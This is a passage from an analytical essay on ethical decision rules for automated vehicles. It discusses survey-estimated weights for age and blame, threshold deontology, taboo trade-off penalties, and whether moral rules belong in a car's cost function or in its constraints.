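The curve depends on why age matters. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, complain that the Moral Machine results leave this open. People may spare children because children are vulnerable and slow to get out of the way, or because they have not yet had their share of life. The first reason would also raise the weight given to frail old people, while the second would lower it. A survey that only compares children with adults in their prime cannot be used to distinguish the two reasons.

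The idea of a fair share has a name in health economics, "fair innings". Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, discusses it as a basis for weighted benefit-cost analysis, a method in which a government counts gains to some people more heavily than gains to others. In the original version, by the philosopher John Harris, everyone has a claim to reach some threshold age, and the years after it are a bonus that others' needs can override. That gives a weight with a step in it. A smoother version treats fair innings as aversion to unequal lifespans:

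W = Σ g(length of each person's life)

W is social welfare, and g is a curve that flattens as life gets longer. Ten more years therefore add more to W if they go to someone who would otherwise die at 20 than to someone who would otherwise die at 70. The two gains would be equal if we only counted life-years.

Hammitt describes a French survey that separates the two views. Adler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 residents to give a single treatment to one of two patients of different ages. When it would add the same number of years to either life, about half chose the younger patient, a third would treat the two equally and a fifth chose the older one. Across several such questions with different benefits, 65% of respondents gave answers that fit a consistent rule. Of these respondents, 40% followed fair innings, 30% followed equality, 17% favoured the older patient and 13% went by the number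 of years gained. Remaining life-years are therefore the age weight with the least support in this survey, although they are the easiest to compute and to defend in theory. Hammitt concludes that weights are likely to be lower for older people, but that data alone can't determine them, so someone has to choose them by judgement.

Life-years and fair innings both fit the Swedish results poorly. Both are claims about how bad each death is, so they give a reason to change the multiplier but not the constant, and most of the Swedish age effect is in the constant. Respondents seem to have been influenced more by an objection to turning a car towards children at all than by how much each child would lose.

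### Fault in degrees and fault in doubt

The best-known figure for blame comes from rail safety. In *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey and colleagues (2010) studied how the value of preventing a death depends on how responsible the victim was for it. According to Habla and colleagues' summary, the value was about 50% lower when the victim was to blame, but was not reduced when the victim was a child who had behaved irresponsibly.

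A discount of 50% is a multiplier of one half, as in the third row of the first table above. It gives a break-even number of 5.96 for five jaywalkers, close to the Swedish estimate of 5.80, but 3.85 for one jaywalker, far from 2.36. The two studies need not contradict each other, because a question about spending on rail safety has no option of steering a train towards anyone. There is therefore no constant for blame to reduce, and people's views about fault have to appear in the value of a life. A designer can't apply the rail discount unchanged to a function with a large constant.

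Fault also comes in degrees. A pedestrian who runs out on red for a dare is more at fault than one who misreads a broken signal. The obvious extension is to score fault from 0 to 1 and scale the adjustment in proportion, so that half the fault gives half the adjustment. The Swedish data provide no evidence for this linear relationship, because every respondent in BLAME read about the same clear violation.

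*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts responsibility into a planner that compares risks rather than certain deaths. Its risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms, which cover the total risk, its equal distribution, the worst-off person, and responsibility. The responsibility term accounts for blame by giving less consideration, though still some, to road users who are responsible for the risk.

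A car may also be unsure who is at fault. Its cameras may have seen the pedestrian clearly and the traffic light only for a moment. A designer who follows expected utility would weight the two cases by their probability. If p is the probability that a lone pedestrian is jaywalking, the Swedish estimates give

break-even number = 4.38 − 2.02 × p

With three passengers, the car swerves if the probability that the pedestrian is jaywalking is above about 68%. With four, the threshold falls to 19%. Just above that lower threshold, the pedestrian is probably innocent, but the car kills her because of the chance that she is jaywalking.

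Most legal systems would not punish someone who was only 19% likely to be guilty. A designer could instead ignore blame until the evidence passes a high threshold, but the car's behaviour would then change suddenly at that threshold. The Swedish respondents knew for certain that the light was red, so their answers are not evidence for either method.

### Whether the features simply add up

All of these formulas assume that each feature makes its own contribution, whatever else is true of the people involved. A jaywalking child would test this assumption, but none of the three Swedish groups saw one. An additive function would predict a break-even number of 3.92, which is 4.38 minus 2.02 for blame plus 1.56 for age. A car with four passengers would then swerve into a ten-year-old who crossed on red, but not into an adult who crossed lawfully. If people don't hold children responsible, as the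 rail study found, the blame term should disappear, the number should be 5.94, and the car should stay in its lane.

The Moral Machine data contain such combinations by the thousand. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted choice models of increasing complexity and tested each on a fifth of the data that they had held back. The fullest of these models gives each side a value:

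v(side) = Σ u(i) × l(i) + Σ λ(m) × f(m)

The first sum adds the utilities for the characters on that side. The second adds fixed amounts for principles, in this case one penalty if the car must swerve to save the side and another if its members are crossing illegally. The penalty for blame applies once to the whole side, so it doesn't grow with the number of jaywalkers.

The researchers also trained a neural network on the same inputs. The network can combine features in any way that improves its predictions, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how much of the behaviour is predictable. Where it predicted clearly better than the choice model, the formula was missing something.

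| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| People and animals weighted differently | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| Separate weights plus swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| The same plus the type of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The simple additive model is nearly as good as the network by these percentages, but its predictions for some dilemmas are far off. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The additive model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because it penalizes both swerving and saving someone who is crossing illegally, but 78% saved her. In another, the car is heading for a boy who is crossing illegally and could swerve into an old man who is crossing legally. The model predicted that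 35% would save the boy, but 65% did.

A survey researcher can tolerate such errors if they are rare, but a car that followed this function would run over the pregnant woman to spare the cat.

Agrawal and colleagues found that illegal crossing and swerving matter much less when the choice is between people and animals, or when the two sides differ only in age. They added terms for six types of dilemma, such as old against young, which closed most of the gap with the network. The weight of the penalty on swerving also differed greatly between dilemmas about age and those about sex or fitness. This agrees with the Swedish results, where the constant changes with who is on the road.

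*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a larger follow-up on 15.2 million decisions. The researchers compared their model with the neural network rather than with the data, because the biggest errors in so large a dataset are often flukes. In one dilemma, more than 99% of 649 respondents appeared to choose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, a result that neither the model nor the network predicted. With this method they identified three further patterns and confirmed them in separate experiments: criminal dehumanisation, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility. The second is consistent with the exception for children in the rail study. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) reports similar evidence from simulated respondents, whose choices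 a neural network predicted better than a standard Bayesian model did whenever the Bayesian model assumed the wrong formula.

Adding terms for the type of dilemma helps predict people's answers, but it makes a poor decision rule because the type depends on both sides at once. If one more man joins the child's side, the dilemma is no longer purely about age, and the special term for age no longer applies. An option therefore has no fixed value, and with three options the car might prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Hammitt describes a similar result by the economist Itai Sher, who showed that weights chosen freely for whatever features seem relevant can rank policies in a circle. Interactions between features of the same person, such as a blame term that doesn't apply to children, avoid this problem because each option still has a single score.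 A designer can safely include those interactions if a survey has measured them.

### The Ethical Goal Function

A recent Dutch project puts blame, age, legality and harm into one formula. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, call it an Ethical Goal Function. They recruited 89 people with posters and announcements on a university campus and dropped two who failed basic checks. Each participant answered 24 questions from a pool of 30, choosing between two actions by a self-driving car or making no choice. The questions described each action in words by six attributes with four levels each:

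- physical harm, from none to death
- psychological harm
- moral responsibility, meaning how far the person at risk caused the danger
- fair innings, meaning how much of a full life that person has had
- the legality of the car's own action
- environmental harm

The function works in two stages. It first sorts each action into low physical harm (none or minor injury) or high physical harm (severe injury or death). If the actions fall into different classes, the car takes the low-harm action. If they fall into the same class, the car adds up the weights of all six attributes for each action and takes the action with the higher total. Low-harm and high-harm dilemmas have separate sets of weights. Some of the high-harm weights are as follows.

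| Attribute level | Weight in high-harm dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Severe injury | +0.46 |
| Death | −0.70 |
| Person at risk has no responsibility, compared with full responsibility | −1.90 |
| Person at risk has lived part of a life, compared with a full one | −1.77 |
| Person at risk has lived very little of a life, compared with a full one | −1.30 |
| Car commits a severe legal violation | −1.87 |

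Every action in these dilemmas caused either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference of 1.15 between the two is meaningful. The positive weight on severe injury does not mean that participants liked injuries. Because the difference is smaller than the 1.90 for responsibility, a car with this function would, all else being equal, kill a pedestrian who was fully responsible for the danger rather than severely injure one who was not responsible. It would also let someone die rather than commit a severe traffic violation that left the person severely injured. The first stage does not prevent either outcome, because it puts severe injury and death in the same class.

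The participants are unlikely to have wanted this. All of them said afterwards that a car should always consider physical harm, while 15% said the same of moral responsibility and 13% of legality. Problems with the estimates are a likelier explanation. Many of the estimates are so strongly correlated that the data can barely separate them. Gros and colleagues found 13 such pairs in the high-harm model and 30 in the low-harm one. They also report a constant for each of the three answers, although only differences between constants affect a choice. They then cut the models to about 14 terms each, and these simpler models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing.

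With that caution, the weights suggest that participants made one distinction about fault, between people who were fully responsible and everyone else. In high-harm dilemmas, the penalty for harming someone rises by at least 1.40 when their responsibility drops from full to any lower level, and the penalties at those lower levels lie within 0.5 of each other. A utility function that is linear in a fault score would miss this distinction. The age weights show a slight hump, with a bigger penalty for harming someone partway through life than someone near the start, but both figures are imprecise.

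The Ethical Goal Function does not capture aversion to acting. Its two actions are not labelled "stay" and "swerve" or anything similar, and the constant on "no choice" mainly reflects people's willingness to answer. Gros and colleagues also did not test interactions. Yet some participants explained that responsibility mattered less to them when the person at risk was a child. Covey and colleagues found the same exception on the railways, but the function cannot represent it.

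The participants also don't represent Dutch society. Four in five were between 18 and 24, nearly as many were students, and only 8% relied mainly on a car. Even within this group, agreement was modest, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step and plan to revise it by showing people its decisions in simulations. They could usefully start with dilemmas that involve jaywalking children and dilemmas that weigh a guilty person's death against an innocent person's injury.

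## The case for treating moral rules as costs

A rule against turning a car towards bystanders is easy to accept with one life on each side, but much harder when the vehicle is a full bus and there is one person on the pavement. Anyone who wants the rule with an exception for the bus has to decide how full the bus must be. Treating the rule as a cost gives a numerical way to decide. In the Swedish function the number is the constant, worth about 3.3 passengers' lives when the pedestrians are lawful adults, and the car breaks the rule once enough lives outweigh it. In their 2021 editorial, Chorus and colleagues called moral choice models an "obvious candidate" for giving artificial agents a moral compass.

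Philosophers have a reply, developed in work unrelated to cars, to a common objection to treating moral rules as costs. Many people will feel that a moral rule is a different kind of thing from a cost, and that assigning it one misses the point of the rule.

### Writing the rule into the outcome

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, imagines a critic of consequentialism who raises the case of a doctor who murders a healthy patient for her organs. The consequentialist answers that the critic has not counted the murder itself among the consequences. An outcome in which a doctor has murdered a patient can rank below one in which more people die of natural causes, so a consequentialist can condemn the murder.

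Brown quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier (1993) for counting the morally relevant features of an act, according to a given theory, among its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, outcomes are ranked first by broken promises and everything else only breaks ties, just as second letters affect alphabetical order only when the first letters match. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that it works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

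The recipe requires a broad definition of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if someone performed it, not only what the act causes. The outcome of swerving therefore includes four living passengers, a dead pedestrian and the fact that the car killed her by turning towards her. The constant is the penalty for that last fact.

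Philosophers disagree about what treating moral rules as costs achieves. Some want to keep the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, while avoiding the unpleasant conclusions of utilitarianism. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, finds three separate arguments in the literature, two of them incompatible, and thinks that none should trouble a committed non-consequentialist. A carmaker's planning software already works by scoring options, so the carmaker only needs scores that produce the right decisions. A penalty can keep a car in its lane as reliably as respect for pedestrians' rights would. Brown defines consequentialism in a similarly undemanding way, as a claim about which acts are right and not about why they are right.

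### What one ranking leaves out

Brown argues that even under this broad definition, some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. He divides consequentialism into three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and describes theories that violate each.

Agent neutrality means that everyone shares the same ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a shared ranking Abe should break his, which conflicts with the common-sense view that he should keep it. Many consequentialisers therefore let the ranking depend on who is acting, so that Abe gives his own promises special weight. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown that even an agent-neutral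 theory of value is consistent with restrictions like the one against Abe breaking his promise.

This is hardly a problem for a single car, because its constant applies only to its own swerves. But suppose one car in a fleet could swerve into a pedestrian and block the road, stopping two others behind it from each swerving into someone else. The first car stays in its lane if each car's utility function includes only its own swerves, but it kills the pedestrian if the company programs the fleet as one agent that minimises the total cost of swerving. The survey constant is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide separately whose swerves it covers.

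The condition on moral dilemmas excludes theories on which every available act is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has a top option, which counts as right. Some of the Swedes who left every question blank may have thought that both answers were wrong, which no utility function could have recorded. The car still has to do something, so this limitation matters more for moral theory than for the software.

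Dominance still has to justify the remaining part of a single ranking, which is consistency across sets of options. If a car should choose the left lane over the right when those are its only options, adding a third lane should not make the right lane better than the left. The terms that Agrawal and colleagues added for types of dilemma can violate this requirement.

A single ranking also can't easily represent permissions. Many people think that someone may sacrifice himself to save others but doesn't have to. Consequentialisers usually represent this with two rankings. In one version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, the first ranking counts only the good of others, while the second counts everyone's good but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. A car programmed this way could end up with two permissible options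 and no way to choose between them, unless its owner had set a preference beforehand. Scholars also dispute whether such permissions apply to a policy for everyone. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, defends them for public decisions against the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, who would keep only the prohibitions.

Passing all these tests would still not give the designer a formula like the Swedish one, which adds up separate weights. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling 2021) shows how restrictive addition is. Two villains each plan to flip one of two switches, and a bomb will destroy all life if the switches end up in different positions. People should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. If each villain is scored +1 for getting through and −1 for failing, the weighted sum must be negative whenever panic is out of place. That sum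 is w1 + w2 if both get through and −w1 − w2 if neither does. These cannot both be negative, so no weights work.

Keeling accepts that a defender of addition can explain this case away, because the real reason to panic is the explosion. His more serious objection is that an additive model with its cut-off fixed at zero can represent only one of two ordinary kinds of rule. "Swerve only if the passengers are in the majority and the pedestrians are jaywalking" requires both factors, while the same rule with "or" requires only one. A designer can obtain either rule by adding a suitable constant to move the cut-off. Keeling denies that any plausible modification saves the additive model as an account of what people ought to do. For a machine, it may be enough that the formula gives the right answers in the cases it will meet, and a designer can check this.

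### A threshold is a constant

Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the moral theory closest to treating rules as costs. Unlike absolute deontology, it lets a prohibition give way when enough is at stake. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina (2010) propose adding such prohibitions to cost-benefit analysis, which they consider objectionable because it judges acts and rules only by their outcomes. They would use a mathematical threshold function to decide whether an act that infringes a prohibition is permissible, and they apply the idea to free speech, discrimination, contracts, paternalism and the fight against terrorism.

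A simple threshold function requires the benefit of an act to exceed its harm by some fixed amount K. For a car that would kill pedestrians to save its passengers, with each pedestrian's death weighted by w, the condition is:

passengers − w × pedestrians > K

In the choice model with a constant K, measured in passengers' deaths, the car swerves if −K − w × pedestrians > −passengers. Rearranging gives passengers − w × pedestrians > K, the same condition as before. A threshold deontologist with an additive threshold and a car with an alternative-specific constant will therefore make the same choices in every case of this kind, even though the deontologist sees K as the point at which a prohibition lapses and the car's utility function treats it as a penalty for breaking the prohibition.

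A threshold can also be multiplicative. In that case the benefit must exceed the harm by some factor R:

passengers > R × pedestrians

This too is a utility function, but R is a weight on pedestrians' lives and there is no constant. The two kinds of threshold can agree about small crashes and disagree about larger ones. Suppose a designer sets both to match the Swedish break-even number of 4.38 for one lawful pedestrian. If a minibus with 12 passengers is heading for a rock and there are five pedestrians in the other lane, the additive threshold requires more than 8.59 passengers, so the minibus swerves. The multiplicative threshold requires more than 21.9, so it stays in its lane and all 12 die. (Both figures come from the published coefficients.)

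The Swedish answers fit the additive version better. The model could have fitted a multiplicative threshold with a constant near zero and a large relative weight on pedestrians, but its best fit had a large constant and a relative weight of 1.05. However, the survey had at most five people on each side, and the two versions often agree at those numbers, so it is weak evidence about larger groups, such as the passengers in a minibus.

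Wonnell doubts that any straight-line formula can capture people's intuitions, but his example rules out only formulas that are purely multiplicative or purely additive. We might think it right to kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Yet the same ratio would forbid killing 10 million people with an atomic bomb to save the entire human race of 7 billion. A purely additive threshold would be too permissive, since a surplus of 9,990 lives would be enough to justify killing 10 million people to save slightly more than 10 million. A straight line with both terms, like the Swedish function, can satisfy both of Wonnell's judgements. With K = 5,000 and R = 500, killing ten people requires saving 10,000 lives, and killing 10 million requires saving about 5 billion.

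Some values may not trade against each other at all. Wonnell notes that Zamir and Medina give lives priority over money in the alphabetical way described above. A car could do the same by comparing damage to property only when the risks to people are equal. In practice the risks would never be exactly equal, so the designer would have to decide how small a difference to ignore.

### Penalties for forbidden trades

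A constant cost for swerving is the same whatever the reason. Other models make the moral cost depend on what is being traded. The psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock use "taboo trade-off" for an exchange that people find offensive to consider, such as giving up human lives for money. In their terms, choosing between some lives and others is tragic rather than taboo.

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added a term for this to the standard choice model:

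V(policy) = Σ β × change in each feature + τ × taboo

Here taboo is 1 if the policy makes something "sacred" worse and something "secular" better than they are now, and 0 otherwise. So the penalty τ applies to accepting more deaths in exchange for lower taxes, but not to paying higher taxes to prevent deaths.

The researchers asked 99 Dutch car commuters to vote for or against 16 versions of a national road scheme. Each version raised or lowered vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Nine versions involved at least one taboo trade. The estimated penalty for a taboo trade was −0.44, about three quarters of the weight on a 20-minute increase in travel time. It was barely significant, and only if one assumes in advance that it cannot be positive. When the researchers let the penalty vary between people, its mean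 was −0.65 and its standard deviation 1.53. If the penalty is normally distributed, about a third of people had no aversion to such trades or even liked them.

A more useful result for carmakers is that adding the taboo term lowered the constant in favour of the existing situation from 0.93 to 0.63. Some of what looked like attachment to the status quo was an objection to particular trades. The Swedish constant could also include objections to particular trades, but not this taboo, because the Swedish respondents were weighing lives against other lives.

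A taboo penalty would matter more in ordinary driving, when a car decides how closely to pass a cyclist to save a few seconds. How the designer defines the penalty is then important. Chorus and colleagues compare each option with the status quo. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, compare each option with the others available. In their survey of 708 Dutch people about health insurance, adding the penalty to the model lowered the estimated willingness to pay for saving 1,000 lives from 1.98 to 0.57 euros a month. In a second survey, about organ transplants, the average penalty was not statistically significant.

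Comparing options with one another is reasonable in a survey but risky in a car. Suppose a car can drive down a street fast, at medium speed or slowly, and these options score 0, −0.8 and −1.6 before any taboo penalty. An option is taboo, and loses 1 point, if it is quicker but more dangerous than another option on the list. With only the first two options, fast scores −1 and medium scores −0.8, so the car chooses medium. Adding the slow option makes medium taboo as well, which lowers its score to −1.8. Fast now has the best score, at −1, so adding a safer option has made the car drive faster. Measuring every option against one fixed reference avoids this, because adding an option then leaves the other scores unchanged.

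### Homo moralis

*Homo moralis* is economists' name for an agent that cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used it to train a language model. Without its terms for envy and guilt, the utility function is:

U = (1 − κ) × (payoff given what the other player will probably do) + κ × (payoff if the other player did the same as I do)

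The number κ is the weight a player puts on the moral question, for example in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 37.5 points from cooperating and 57.5 from defecting, a 20-point advantage for defecting. If both did the same, she would get 65 points from cooperating and 25 from defecting, a 40-point advantage for cooperating. She gives the first advantage weight 1 − κ and the second weight κ, so she cooperates if κ is above one third.

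Lu and colleagues estimated κ at 0.05 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, based on its choices in similar games. They cite an estimate of 0.10 for human players. They warn that such estimates summarise the model's behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside it. They then calculated the best strategies for a self-interested agent and for *homo moralis*, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on examples of each.

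The researchers also gave both copies dilemmas about self-driving cars, and both endorsed saving more lives. But the self-interested copy was less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice passengers if its own family might be inside, while the moral copy's answer did not depend on who the passengers were. The moral copy's function encodes impartiality and has no term for swerving.

*Homo moralis* also responds to higher stakes differently from a constant. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both parts of U by ten, so the choice stays the same, as it would with a multiplicative threshold. A constant matters less as the number of lives grows, so the car breaks the rule when enough lives are at stake. Training on examples has a further drawback for a carmaker. The model learns to imitate choices that fit the function but does not calculate the function, so an engineer has to infer κ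 from the model's behaviour, whereas K can be read in a planner's code.

### A charge for swerving or for killing

The Swedish respondents knew exactly who would die, but a real car has to estimate probabilities, and the consequentialising argument gives little help with those. Brown leaves out risk for simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an uncertain act has a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, but doesn't develop the point.

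Suppose swerving would kill a lone pedestrian with probability q. If the constant K is a penalty for acting, the car subtracts all of K from the expected utility of swerving towards her, whatever q is. If K is a penalty for killing, the car subtracts qK. A designer could also have the car subtract all of K when q is above some limit, such as 50%, and nothing below it. The table gives the smallest number of passengers for whom the car would swerve under each rule, calculated from the Swedish coefficients for lawful adults.

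| Risk if the car continues / swerves | Charge for acting | Charge for killing | Charge above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers 100% / pedestrian 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Passengers 100% / pedestrian 10% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Passengers 10% / pedestrian 10% | 35 | 5 | 2 |

All three rules fit the survey equally well but lead to very different choices when outcomes are uncertain. A penalty for acting makes the car let three passengers die rather than endanger a pedestrian who would probably survive. The penalty barely shrinks even if her risk falls to one in a million, so the car could hardly steer around anything with people nearby. With a limit at 50%, a tiny change in the car's risk estimate can add a penalty equivalent to more than three lives.

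A penalty for killing is the most sensible of the three. It gives the same answer when both risks fall in the same proportion, and the Swedish results offer it some indirect support. The constant is less than half as large when the pedestrians are jaywalking, whereas a penalty for turning the wheel would not depend on whether they were crossing legally. Still, a penalty for acting is not absurd, because someone who drives at a pedestrian and misses has already wronged her. A survey could distinguish between the two penalties by varying the pedestrian's chance of survival. Risk is a harder problem for absolute prohibitions, because they set no penalty that a low probability could reduce.

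### One death or five

The Swedish constant applies once, however many pedestrians die. If the designer adds it for every victim, it becomes part of the weight on a pedestrian's life. The threshold is then multiplicative, and a multiplicative threshold fits the Swedish answers less well.

But a single charge per act has strange effects when the risks to different people are linked. Suppose swerving endangers two pedestrians, each with a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one, whether or not their fates are independent. If they are independent, the chance of killing at least one pedestrian is 75%, and the expected charge is 2.5 passengers. If the pedestrians are so close together that either both die or neither does, the chance is 50% and the expected charge is 1.7 passengers. The car therefore prefers the swerve that kills both or neither. A designer who dislikes this could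 charge for each expected victim, but the threshold would then rise steeply with the size of the group.

It is no clearer how to count acts than how to count victims. If one car swerves into two pedestrians, the constant is added once, for a total cost of 5.4 passengers. If two cars each swerve into one pedestrian, it is added twice, for a total of 8.8. A company that minimised the total over its fleet would therefore sometimes concentrate the deaths in one crash. Chorus and colleagues tried a version of their model that added a penalty for every taboo trade, but their data gave no reliable estimates for it. They could estimate a single penalty, but this doesn't show that people apply the penalty only once.

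### What counts as staying on course

The Swedish survey offered two options, labelled "continue" and "swerve". A trajectory planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. It may compare thousands of unlabelled paths that differ by a few centimetres or a little braking.

If continuing meant holding the steering wheel still, the car would leave the road on a bend. Defining it as following the lane works better, but the designer must then decide whether braking counts as continuing. The designer could also define it as following the path that the planner chose a moment ago. But planners update their plans many times a second, so after the first small turn, the swerve would be the existing plan and the rest of it would carry no penalty. Applying the penalty again at every update would make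 the total for a long swerve far too high.

The boundary also causes a problem. If the constant applies as soon as the car crosses a line, two nearly identical paths can be scored 3.3 lives apart, and the planner will favour paths that stop just short of the line. Chorus and colleagues had a similar difficulty estimating their taboo penalty, because standard methods need a function without jumps. They suggested replacing the step with a steep S-shaped curve. A planner could do the same, with the penalty rising gradually as the path departs from the default, but it would then slightly penalise harmless corrections.

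A better definition would be based on what happens to people instead of on the steering. The designer specifies a default path from the moment the car first detects the danger, such as following the lane with full braking. A path then incurs the charge in proportion to the probability that it kills someone who would have survived the default. This matches the falling-rock story, in which the pedestrians were safe until the car turned. A swerve onto an empty verge incurs no charge, as it should. But the charge still depends on the choice of default. If the designer decides that a careful driver would have moved left anyway, the people on the left lose their protection.

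Research on AI safety has the same problem in a more general form. Some proposals for limiting an agent's side effects penalise it for making the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. That baseline is harmless for a robot sitting on a shelf, but for a car already moving at 80 kilometres an hour, doing nothing could mean no longer steering. A penalty measured against the resulting crash would allow almost any action.

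### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander challenged threshold deontology in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), and the best-known charge against such theories is that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is wrong to kill one person to save four, it is hard to see why adding a fifth should make it right. With the Swedish coefficients, a fifth person does make the difference. Four people in a car would therefore have an odd incentive to pick up a hitchhiker, because the pedestrian would then lose her protection and their own chances in a crash dilemma could improve.

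One reply is that every practical rule draws a line somewhere. A speed limit of 50 could have been 49, and no one concludes that there should be no limit. A line can be useful without being uniquely correct. But people's lives depend on this one, and its defenders should give some reason why it belongs near five rather than near fifty.

The utility function provides a better reply. Each additional passenger adds the same amount to the case for swerving, so the value of an outcome does not jump at the threshold. The decision flips there because the car must either swerve or stay on course. With four passengers, staying on course is better by 0.38 of a passenger's death, and with five, swerving is better by 0.62. Choosing the wrong option in either case is therefore a small mistake by the function's own measure. Counting lives also makes the decision flip abruptly, when the number of passengers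 rises from one to two. However, this reply does not explain the size of K. Someone who simply counts lives can derive a K of zero from a principle, and someone who accepts no exceptions can derive an infinite K, but a threshold deontologist cannot derive a value this way.

Surveys supply a number from outside the theory, which makes the choice less arbitrary in the sense that no single philosopher or engineer has to invent it. But an average of public opinion may not have any moral authority, especially when individual constants vary as widely as they did in Sweden.

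Some deontologists would reject the numerical threshold altogether. Wonnell cites the legal scholar Charles Fried, who treats catastrophes as extreme situations in which the normal categories of right and wrong do not apply. On that view, the rule was never meant to cover such cases, so there is no threshold at which it gives way. A planner needs a more definite criterion, because it has to detect those cases in a fraction of a second.

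Wonnell's own worry is a political one, that moderate deontology leaves so much freedom in deciding which acts are prohibited, and when a prohibition can be overridden, that people can use it to justify what they already wanted. Publishing a constant that anyone can inspect does not prevent this, because the result depends on how the designer applies it. In the table of risks above, the same constant requires 2, 5 or 35 passengers when everyone faces a 10% chance of death. A company that wanted its cars to favour their passengers could choose the rule that requires two and still advertise the Swedish number.

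## The case for constraints outside the utility function

With the Swedish coefficients, saving five passengers is enough to justify killing a pedestrian who was in no danger until the car turned. Someone who believes in moral constraints would still object if the threshold were fifty, because a large enough benefit would still override the rule against killing her. A constraint removes an option before the car compares utilities, so the option's benefits are never weighed.

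A constraint can also limit what information the car uses. Under such a constraint, the car may count the people in each path but may not consider their age or sex, however strongly the public would like it to. People who hold this view think age is the wrong kind of reason for deciding who dies, so they object to giving it even a small weight.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give an argument for excluding some features whatever a survey finds. If a culture placed less value on members of an ethnic minority, a car that followed the culture's average preferences would reproduce that bias. The Moral Machine never asked about race, but leaving it out was itself an ethical choice that a survey of preferences can't justify. The argument is strong because the Moral Machine did ask about sex, fitness and social status, and its results give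 no reason to include those features but not race.

### Costs and constraints in a car's controller

The dispute has a close counterpart in engineering. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare consequentialism to the cost function in a car's control software and deontology to the constraints. One of their example cost functions has two terms:

J = C1 × Σ e(i)² + C2 × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

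Here e(i) is the distance between the car and its desired path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at step j. The software plans a short way ahead and chooses the steering that makes J smallest. A larger C2 makes the car steer more gently and stray further from its path.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against adding a third term for hitting a pedestrian and weighting it a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. They also think such a weight hides a clear order of importance. It makes more sense to require the car to avoid collisions however abruptly it has to steer, and to minimise J only over the paths that avoid them.

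The argument for constraints is convincing for collisions and comfort, since nobody wanted the car to trade one against the other. It doesn't settle what the car should do when lives are at risk whichever option it chooses.

Gerdes and Thornton would make traffic laws costs, even though the laws look like natural constraints. Human drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked car, and they routinely drive a little over the speed limit. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop, while human drivers often rolled through. In one of the simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car brakes and stays there, and the drivers behind it face a bigger obstacle. If the edges are costs, the car can pass on the left when no one is coming, or use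 the shoulder.

Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, divided a car's duties in this way. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, summarise the division:

| Costs, which the car weighs | Constraints, which it must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Following the planned path | Avoiding obstacles |
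| Passengers' comfort | Limits on how fast the vehicle's controls can change |
| Traffic laws | |

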